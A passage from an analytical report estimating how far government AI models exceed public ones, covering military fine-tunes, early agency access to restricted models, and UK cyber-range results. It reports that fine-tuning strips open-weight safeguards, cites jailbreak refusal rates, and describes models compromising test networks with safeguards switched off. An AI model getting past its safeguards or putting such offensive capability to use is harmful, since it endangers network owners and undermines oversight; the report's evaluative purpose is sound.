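The figure will be too low if the closed model can learn things the stand-in can't. Kimi K3 had no successes at the hardest level of the second test, so reinforcement learning might add nothing there. The same training might raise a closed model from 20 successes to 30. The outsider will probably also have less money, less skill and no secret data.

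The estimate will be too high if the supplier has already given the public base model most of the training that the stand-in lacks. The best closed models have probably had even more training on long tasks than gpt-oss, which gained little from hacking practice. A weaker model also has more easy mistakes for training to correct.

The carried-over gain can therefore serve as a cautious upper bound on tasks that developers already train for heavily, such as ordinary programming, but it is not informative on tasks where the stand-in almost always fails.

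### What later open-weight assessments have found

Work published in 2026 supports OpenAI's decision to assume that refusals would disappear. Casper and colleagues concluded that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers of open-weight models can only hope to make this harder work. They also noted that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse, CTC at West Point found that open-weight models that users had modified in this way had almost no guardrails left.

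Outsiders still struggle to compare assessments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the field's methods as immature and often opaque, partly because publishing the details could help attackers. An analyst who wants to apply a gain measured on one model to another needs those details, including how much training the developer did and on what data.

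Capabilities have advanced quickly. In August 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. Less than a year later Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts without hostile retraining, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The networks differ and the later one had no active defenders, so the two results are not directly comparable. But an agency that could not have bought such an ability in 2025 could soon download it, and any estimate that still used the retrained gpt-oss as its upper bound would by then have been too low.

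## Military and intelligence models whose training is partly known

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss on public, in-house and machine-made examples, so its experiment can't show what military or intelligence data would add to a model. Other developers have trained models on such data, and three of these models are well enough documented to compare.

| | EdgeRunner 20B | ChatBIT | Unit 8200's model |
|---|---|---|---|
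| Developer | EdgeRunner AI, a US company | Researchers linked to China's military | An Israeli military intelligence unit |
| Base model | gpt-oss-20b | An early Llama model | Unknown |
| Specialised data | 1.6 million records from military documents and websites | 100,000 military dialogue records | Reportedly 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from intercepts |
| Tests | Four, made and run by the developer | Run by the developers, measure undefined | None published |
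| Scores | Only relative to GPT-5 | A loose comparison with other models | None published |
| Main thing missing | The base model's scores on the same tests | What the researchers measured | Any evidence of performance |

### EdgeRunner 20B and the claim of parity

EdgeRunner AI sells models that run on a laptop or local server, so soldiers can use them without connecting to a data centre. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. It reports that the fine-tuned model matched GPT-5, one of the best models of the time, on military tasks.

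Other language models produced the training data. One summarised each military document, a second used the summary and a passage to write questions with answers, and a third approved, corrected or discarded each pair. The same process, with different instructions, produced three of the four tests. Three US Army officers then checked those tests. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth test, on cyber operations, without AI help. A separate judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

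FitzGerald and colleagues made twelve comparisons between EdgeRunner 20B and GPT-5, running each test at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three and GPT-5 in two. They counted the other seven as ties because the differences were not significant, but a real difference can also go undetected when a test is too small or too easy.

They withheld the absolute scores, but an outsider can work out a limit on GPT-5's error rate from the standard errors, which measure the statistical uncertainty. On a test with *n* questions and an error rate of *e*, the standard error can be at most about √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*). The paper gives it as a share *s* of GPT-5's error rate, so:

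*e* ≤ 1 / (1 + *n* × *s*²)

For the cyber test, *n* is 142 and *s* is 0.41, so GPT-5 got at most 4% wrong. The last column below gives the formula's result for all four tests at medium reasoning.

| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's | Significant? | GPT-5's error rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer | No | 18% |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | No | 5.5% |
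| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No | 4% |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes | 40% |

GPT-5 missed the equivalent of at most six cyber questions, and EdgeRunner 20B missed about two more. Such an easy test could hardly separate the two models even if one were much better at real cyber operations. On the general test, which has enough questions to detect small differences, EdgeRunner 20B led by at most about two percentage points.

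The questions also favour a model trained on the right manuals. One is about the steps a combat medic should take according to a particular Army publication on field sanitation. GPT-5 had to answer without documents or a browser, while EdgeRunner 20B had been trained on similar material. The team removed test questions that closely matched training records, but the model could still have learned the same facts from differently worded questions. It may also have learned to write answers in the style of the reference answers, which could lead the judge to favour them.

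On tests written by its developer, a model small enough for a laptop came close to GPT-5 at recalling written military doctrine. The tests support that narrow claim, but they can't show parity on military tasks in general, because planning an operation or working through a live computer network involves much more than recall. FitzGerald and colleagues keep the tests hidden on national security grounds, though they invite US service members and civil servants to audit them. Tests written and run by an independent team would provide better evidence.

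The bigger omission for estimating the effect of specialised data is the unmodified gpt-oss-20b's score on the military tests. The training added little if that model already made only slightly more errors than GPT-5, and a lot if it made twice as many. The paper's comparison of training runs doesn't show which is true, because a model that had gone through the data once did as well on the general test, within the margin of error, as one that had gone through it eight times. Either the first pass taught the model most of what it could learn from the data, or there was little to learn.

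GPT-5 may also have declined some questions about combat, and the judge would probably have marked those answers wrong. Some of EdgeRunner 20B's apparent advantage could therefore come from willingness to answer rather than knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues wrote that they were still preparing tests of how often models deflect military requests.

The training brought no significant improvement on six public tests of general ability, such as science and mathematics, and only one significant loss, in school mathematics at low reasoning. But the company needed more than 40 training runs to find good settings. In one comparison, multiplying the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) by ten roughly doubled the errors on the general military test. A supplier in a hurry could therefore deliver a specialised model that is worse than its base model, even in its speciality.

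### ChatBIT

Six Chinese researchers described an AI model called ChatBIT in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions are under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to the Reuters story *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the team fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models for dialogue and question-answering on military subjects. The researchers hoped to use it later for planning, training simulations and command decisions.

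The story names Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, as the base model but dates its release to February 2023. Meta released the original Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2, so that is more likely to be the base. The uncertainty matters because the choice of base model usually affects performance more than the amount of fine-tuning data does.

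The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they defined performance, and the claim does not show how close ChatBIT came to GPT-4. It also does not show how much the military data added, because that would require the base model's score. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what the model could do or whether the PLA had put it into service.

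Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of text fragments used to train most models. The small number of records is a fair reason to doubt that ChatBIT gained much general ability, but a weaker reason to doubt that it improved at narrow military tasks, where a few thousand good examples can be enough. Meta also had an interest in playing down the result, because its licence prohibited military use and the company had little power to enforce the ban.

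### What Chinese procurement notices show

By 2025, PLA units were asking for systems built on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. Private firms had won most of the contracts. These documents are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the PLA's procurement platform each day. However, the PLA may publish only its less sensitive requests.

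In its own, smaller count, Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in one, according to The Jerusalem Post. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders seen by Cheung and Lau's publisher, the Jamestown Foundation. DeepSeek appeared most often in both counts, but neither shows how many of the systems the PLA received.

The PLA's requests for AI systems cover a wide range of work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from April 2026, draws on thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA published over three years. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province requested a training ground for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In August 2025 another unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing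 and flight path analysis. The PLA also asked for models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

These are mostly requests for finished systems that include a model, and a contractor could meet many of them with an unmodified model, a document library and suitable software. They therefore provide less evidence about specialised training than ChatBIT does. Specialised training is more plausible in a request from May 2025, in which a PLA laboratory sought sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Qwen model. Sixteen of these chips have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Running the larger model takes about 140 gigabytes and fully fine-tuning it by the usual methods takes roughly 1,100, so the chips would probably have been enough to retrain it. The notice doesn't show that the laboratory received the chips or retrained the model.

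Chinese military publications are a poor substitute for test results. Cheung and Lau describe researchers who praise DeepSeek's efficiency and others who report small test samples and unstable tactical advice. In one assessment they cite, experts at an army academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones and recommend the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions have the same number of parameters. The experts may have meant smaller derivatives, or they may have misunderstood the models.

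In its June 2025 report *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, because a contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. A contractor's claim is better evidence of delivery than a tender is, but contractors have reasons to exaggerate what they have sold.

All the model requests that McFaul and Bresnick give dates for are from 2025, although their collection of notices extends into 2026. The PLA may since have moved to stronger Chinese models, and it could do so without a new public tender if their parameters are free to download. A DeepSeek model from 2025 is therefore a reasonable lower bound for what the PLA has, but a poor upper bound. Unlike those who study Claude Gov, outsiders studying the PLA's models can download the public base model and fine-tune it themselves.

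### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, went much further in using secret data. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call revealed its language model in a joint investigation in March 2025. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed and was still in training in the second half of 2024. The three outlets could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

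The project's self-described leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had already spoken about it at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv. He said that existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects that the army needed to understand. OpenAI had also refused to let the unit run its model on an internal, offline system. After October 2023, the unit called up reservists who worked on language models at large technology companies, and they brought the skills it had lacked.

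*Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a Guardian article reprinted in the Irish Examiner, reports that the training material included phone calls and text messages between Palestinians. Ordinary conversations with no intelligence value were also useful, because the model could learn from them how people speak. One source told +972 Magazine that the unit had used 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance.

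The figure of 100 billion words is hard to reconcile with the investigation's other measure, "millions" of conversations. Ten million conversations would have to average 10,000 words each, or more than an hour of talk at normal speed. Either the unit had far more conversations than that, or most of the words came from elsewhere, such as Arabic websites and books. The secret text could therefore total much less than 100 billion words.

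The scale suggests something closer to a main training run than to ordinary fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether the unit started from scratch or continued training an open-weight model, which could make a large difference to the model's abilities. A model trained only on Arabic conversations might follow a dialect well but reason badly, while one that began as a good general model might be good at both.

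The evidence that the model exists is strong, because an officer spoke about it in public and three sources confirmed it. The only evidence about its ability is what sources hoped it would do, which was to answer questions about individuals by combining large quantities of surveillance material. This could make it easier to select people for arrest. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose employees joined the project as reservists, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. No one has published a test of how often this model does so.

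Sayedoff's point about dialects applied to the public models of a few years ago. An outsider could check whether it still holds by recording conversations between consenting Palestinian speakers and asking current public models questions about the recordings. If the best public model answered 95% correctly, a secret model could be at most five percentage points better on similar material, whereas a score of 60% would allow a gap of up to 40 points.

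### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a similar step for commercial models. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre on classified data such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right security clearance.

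The Pentagon planned to train the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how well they performed. If it recorded their scores before and after that training, it would have the comparison missing for EdgeRunner 20B.

It is unknown whether any training on classified data has begun. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the May 2026 agreements concerned deploying models on classified networks, which a company can do without training them further. Vincent wrote in September of "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, but that portal handles only unclassified work, and "tuned" could refer to settings or safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the portal's ChatGPT edition does not use Pentagon data for training. That rules out only one source of training data for one product, and models on classified networks could still be trained on classified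 data.

An estimate made today should therefore allow for such training in its upper bound and assume none in its lower bound.

### Whether secret data adds more than access to documents

People who favour training models for military use argue that the most useful knowledge is not in any document a model could look up. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator who co-founded Smack Technologies: "There is no training set for World War Three." He wants experienced operators to design the tasks a model practises on, such as coordinating aircraft, sensors and munitions to the second, because their knowledge "doesn't exist in doctrinal manuals". Markoff sells such models, so he is not neutral, but his argument has some support from the earlier experiments on reinforcement learning, which found that a few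 complete solutions can help a model combine skills it already has.

Unit 8200's project suggests a second kind of gain. A model can't learn a dialect from a few reports attached to each question. FitzGerald and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that a retrieval system adds about 2,000 fragments of text to a question, roughly the length of a short article. That is enough to find a ship's location, but Unit 8200 reportedly used tens of millions of times as much text. Retrieval is probably also inadequate for teaching a model to recognise a vehicle in a radar image, which takes a great many examples to learn.

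Gains like these would not appear on a public test. A model could score the same as its public counterpart in mathematics, programming and formal Arabic and still understand twice as much of an intercepted call. The agency could measure the difference with its own recordings, but the recordings and the results would be secret.

The case for retrieving documents instead of training on them is strongest when the answer is already written down, as it is for most of EdgeRunner 20B's test questions. An agency can add a new report to the document library immediately, without retraining the model. Retrieval also avoids the risk that a model trained on secrets will disclose them to the wrong user.

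An agency might reduce that danger by keeping one shared model and using LoRA to train a separate set of extra parameters for each group of cleared users. Nothing public shows that an agency does this, and each set would need its own training and testing.

Retrieval also makes it easier for an agency to change suppliers, because a document library can serve a new model with modest changes, while anything trained into the old model is lost. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Vincent that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other models. The work in Palantir's Maven software had moved months earlier. The speed of the move suggests that most of this work did not depend on specialised training that only Claude had. Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he was defending his own decision,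 so this is weak evidence about quality.

Most of the people who explained retrieval to German had founded or run companies that sell it, so they had a commercial interest in promoting it. Retrieval also needs equipment that an agency may not have. In April 2026, GenAI.mil still could not search secret databases outside the portal.

A fair comparison would test a model four ways, with and without specialised training, and with and without documents. Suppose the scores on a set of questions about military doctrine were these:

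| | No documents | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 50% | 80% |
| Specially trained model | 72% | 83% |

In an invented example, training adds 22 points when the models answer from memory but only 3 when they can consult the manuals. Outsiders could run this experiment now with gpt-oss-20b and unclassified Army publications. FitzGerald and colleagues tested only the trained model, and only without documents.

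Until someone fills in such a table, the upper bound should include an allowance for secret training that depends on the task. The allowance can be small for questions that a written report can answer, because a public model tested with similar unclassified documents is probably a good guide to the government version. It should be large for spoken dialects, sensor data and the planning of operations, because no public result limits how much secret training could help. There is little reason to add any allowance for general reasoning. Training on 1.6 million military records did not improve EdgeRunner 20B's general reasoning, and Sherman Williams, an investor in defence start-ups, conceded to Defense One that no AI start-up would beat the big general models on reasoning tests.

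## When agencies get models before the public and when they get them later

An agency that gets the next model early can be ahead of the public without any secret training, and early access may matter more than training. In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, extra training on hacking exercises raised the score by less than the margin of error. But on a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. The two tests are too different to compare their results directly, but an agency with early access to GPT-6 Astra would probably have gained more from it than from fine-tuning GPT-5.6 Sol.

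Delays have the opposite effect from early access, and the Pentagon has had both. In April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using a model that the public could not buy. But most of the Pentagon's staff had to wait until August 31 for a version of ChatGPT.

### Who had Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

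Mythos Preview is not strictly a government version, because private companies also used it and nothing suggests that Anthropic altered it for agencies. But any model that an agency has and the public lacks affects the capability gap in the same way a government version would.

By April 19, around 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had named only 12 of them, and a source told Axios that the NSA was one of the others, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two days later, Axios reported that CISA still had no access. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency got full access only around June 10, about nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

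Part of the delay was administrative. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agency technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get or use the model. For at least seven weeks, one US agency had Mythos Preview while another with an obvious need for it did not. Estimates are better when they name the agency, because an estimate of what "the government" has can hide a difference this large.

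Little is publicly known about what the agencies achieved with the model. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed an account that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Their help, like that of the engineers in OpenAI's contract, could let the NSA do more with the model than public test scores indicate.

By July, CISA was scanning the government's own code for flaws, according to *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026). An insider quoted by CPO Magazine claimed that the team had found a "large number". This claim does not help to bound what the model can do without a count or the result of running another model on the same code.

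The government also influenced who else could use the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the White House rejected a plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had access. Officials had security concerns and believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes the government as apparently trying to monopolise the model. If that is right, the government extended its own lead by delaying other organisations' access. The restriction did not last, and Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

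### How part of the NSA lost access

Early access can also end suddenly. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing national security, and the company had to temporarily pull back its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned on June 19 that they would lose access to Mythos. A second source thought the agency might still have access to earlier versions under older arrangements.

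Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that about a week later the government allowed Anthropic to restore access for selected organisations.

An agency that uses a restricted model through a company's access programme depends on both the company and current rules to keep its access. An analyst who correctly concluded in early June that an NSA team had Mythos 5 could have been wrong by the end of the month. By contrast, Anthropic can't shut down Claude Gov once the Pentagon has deployed it.

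During the same weeks, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Economist quoted the remark, but its defence editor later wrote that a US official believed Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised staff attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses.

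The correction removes any suggestion of an uncontrolled attack, though the model may still have broken in. It also shows that a second-hand remark is weak evidence. Nobody has published how well those networks were defended, what access the testers started with or how much they helped the model. Without these details, the claim can't support even a lower bound on what the model can do.

### When the public caught up

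AISI's tests give a better idea of how long the lead lasted. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4% on expert hacking challenges, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, from another news site, reports three successes for GPT-5.5. The discrepancy hardly matters because ten attempts are too few to distinguish models this close in performance.

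*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that government customers could use GPT-5.6 by August 4, and GPT-5.5 came before it. OpenAI therefore had a model of similar ability within four months of the Mythos announcement, and probably much sooner.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts in July, apparently on the same 32-step attack, shortly before the public could download it. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. Kimi K3 may therefore have been weaker than the original Mythos Preview, or its lower score may have been due to chance. On this one test, the NSA's lead over anyone willing to download a model was about three months.

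The lead would have lasted longer for an agency that received updates. A later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Both checkpoints had the same name, so readers of a report that an agency "has Mythos Preview" can't tell which one it has.

### Testing before release

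Government bodies also get access to new models to test them for safety. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing Mythos in April, according to Axios. Access for testing is usually narrower than access for an agency's daily work, since the purpose is to measure the model. But other agencies can sometimes get access through the testers. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI, Axios reported.

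Pre-release testing can give agencies a very short lead over the public. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI published its results on December 1, after the model was already on sale.

However, the model on sale did not behave like the one AISI had tested. AISI tested a version with its cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not yet use some of the capabilities the testers had seen.

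### Cyber models for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve some hacking ability for users they trust, but in different ways. Anthropic gives the public and restricted versions different names. AIChief's *US Cyber Coordinator Finally Unlocks Mythos Preview, Report Indicates* describes Fable as the safeguarded public version of Mythos. The article is a very short summary of other outlets' reporting, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, Fable and Mythos have much the same skills, and a vetted user's main advantage is that Mythos refuses less. To confirm this, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tasks, with Fable's refusals counted separately.

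OpenAI varies the restrictions by account, refusing a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. It also tested its models against cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, even though the newer model is much better at hacking. So the difference between what approved and ordinary users can do with the same model has probably grown, without any special training for government. But OpenAI chose the prompts itself, and attackers may find new tricks that work more often.

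Restricted releases are easier to study than government versions like Claude Gov, which was announced without scores. AISI published scores for Mythos Preview, and the companies in Project Glasswing could describe what they found with it. An analyst who suspects that an agency has a restricted model can start from this evidence.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

AISI's December result is the strongest public evidence of what a government body can do with a model's safeguards off. Its new test network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks and, unlike them, has no planted weak path, so a model had to find its own way in.

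AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help. The times and costs come from Constantin's account:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

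GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same record, so a lower rate is unlikely. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly weaker evidence because it leaves out any runs that did not finish.

The Pentagon first committed about $2 million to each of its 2025 suppliers, which at these prices would pay for roughly 12,000 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Access to the model and permission to run it without safeguards are therefore likely to limit an agency far more than computing costs do.

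The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its networks before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

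The test sets a lower bound on what an agency could have. GPT-6.2 Astra existed by November 10, and at least one government body could run it with its safeguards off. Another agency with the same model on the same terms could expect to do at least as well in the same conditions, and might do better with specialised tools, secret knowledge of software flaws or a newer unreleased model. But the bound applies to what was available to a government, and no public evidence shows that the NSA or any other intelligence agency had GPT-6.2 Astra that week.

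The test conditions limit how far the bound applies. A setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended, so breaking in from outside could be considerably harder. The test network also had no active defenders. On a real network, security staff would have had a median of 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and shut it out.

These models may be weak at avoiding detection. In a September evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. On simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. AISI's result therefore supports a high lower bound for attacks on a well-built but unwatched network, and a much lower one for attacks on a network with alert defenders.

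A failed test does not set an upper bound in the same way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had compromised a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error helped the model. Even so, anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of what an agency could do with GPT-6 Astra would have had to revise that estimate.

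AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that its staff had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer". In April, only Mythos Preview could complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended network, and it failed in most attempts. NCSC, which reviewed the new network's design, urges all organisations to reconsider their risks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). An agency that got models only a few months before or after the public in 2026 could therefore have had much more or much less capable models than the public did.

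### ChatGPT's late arrival at the Pentagon

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified portal, to help with tasks such as summarising policies and drafting contracts. In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the War Department promised access for all 3 million of its personnel. In mid-June, OpenAI expected the tool to debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The custom version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than forecast.

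Grok took even longer. Around the time the portal opened in December 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement to add it, but Grok for Government arrived on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. Until then staff had only Gemini, so they could not choose the model that suited a task. One defence official preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

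Much of the wait went into security. A former defence official described an "arduous" process in which staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and their permissions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate the requests it will receive. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment around the model, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. This work may make the system safer, but it doesn't make the model more capable, and public models keep improving in the meantime.

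Another official told Nextgov/FCW that ChatGPT Mil is also "separate from the commercial model". The official was explaining why sensitive data needs a separate environment, so the remark is better evidence of separate hosting than of special training or different abilities.

At launch the product offered chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up for a repeated task. The Pentagon planned to add other features "over time", according to Vincent. So even with an up-to-date model, staff would not have had every feature available to commercial customers.

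### Which version the Pentagon received

It is unknown which OpenAI model ChatGPT Mil used when it went live. Neither OpenAI's February announcement nor the launch coverage by Nextgov/FCW and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a version number.

If OpenAI chose the model when work began in February, it was at least half a year old when soldiers first used it. If OpenAI chose later, the newest likely candidate is GPT-5.6. By August 4, government customers could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, a commercial product approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Some civilian agencies may therefore have had a current OpenAI model almost four weeks before the Pentagon's portal had any OpenAI model.

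GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be the model in ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI says it began releasing Astra only days after ChatGPT Mil went live, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. Even if the Pentagon installed the newest public version on August 31, paying customers soon had a better one. Unless the Pentagon updated ChatGPT Mil very quickly, its capability gap was negative in September 2026.

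### Conflicting accounts from users

The official who said that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home spoke to DefenseScoop in the second week of September. ChatGPT had been on GenAI.mil for less than two weeks, so much of the experience behind that estimate was probably with Gemini. The official blamed missing tools, which a newer model alone would not have supplied.

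Under Secretary Emil Michael, by contrast, told reporters that week that the move away from Anthropic had "been great". Michael also claimed, according to Vincent, that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either, though speed is not a measure of ability.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different systems. The unnamed official compared an unclassified portal with a private subscription that had better tools, while Michael compared models inside Maven, on classified networks.

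The age of the models may also explain part of the preference Michael described. The Pentagon began removing Claude after the February dispute, and it probably did not keep testing and installing new versions of a model it was phasing out. Maven's users were therefore probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude model from early 2026 or earlier.

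## A worked estimate for a government version of a leading model

Outsiders have used public evidence to estimate an intelligence agency's secret abilities before. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) combined public algorithms, hardware prices and leaked budgets to judge whether the NSA could break a common form of encryption. The 2019 version corrects some figures from the original 2015 publication. The same approach can produce a rough estimate for a government version of an AI model.

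### What the NSA could afford to decrypt

The encryption used Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The method relies on a large prime number, and millions of servers shared the same few 1,024-bit primes. After completing one enormous calculation for a prime, an attacker would need about 30 days on a single processor core to find the key to each connection that used it. According to the researchers' scans, one such calculation would have exposed the traffic of about two-thirds of virtual private network (VPN) servers.

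Adrian and colleagues started from the largest comparable public calculation, for a 768-bit prime, which took about 5,000 core-years (one core-year is a year's work by one core). A standard formula implies that a 1,024-bit prime would take about 1,220 times as long, or 6 million core-years. They estimated that special chips that could finish the calculation in a year would cost about $13 million, or about 0.1% of the 2012 US codebreaking budget of $10.5 billion.

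They warned that estimates from the formula are often wrong by a factor of 10. But even at $130 million, the chips would have cost little more than 1% of the budget, so the NSA could have afforded them. The agency has never confirmed that it carried out the attack. Leaked NSA documents describe a system for decrypting private network traffic that needs the same inputs as this attack would, but the agency could also have got access to the traffic by other means, such as malware planted in routers.

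Later evidence suggests that the 2015 figures overstated the difficulty of the attack. The researchers predicted that the 768-bit calculation would take 37,000 core-years, over seven times what another team needed in 2016. They also estimated that the 1,024-bit hardware would cost "hundreds of millions of dollars".

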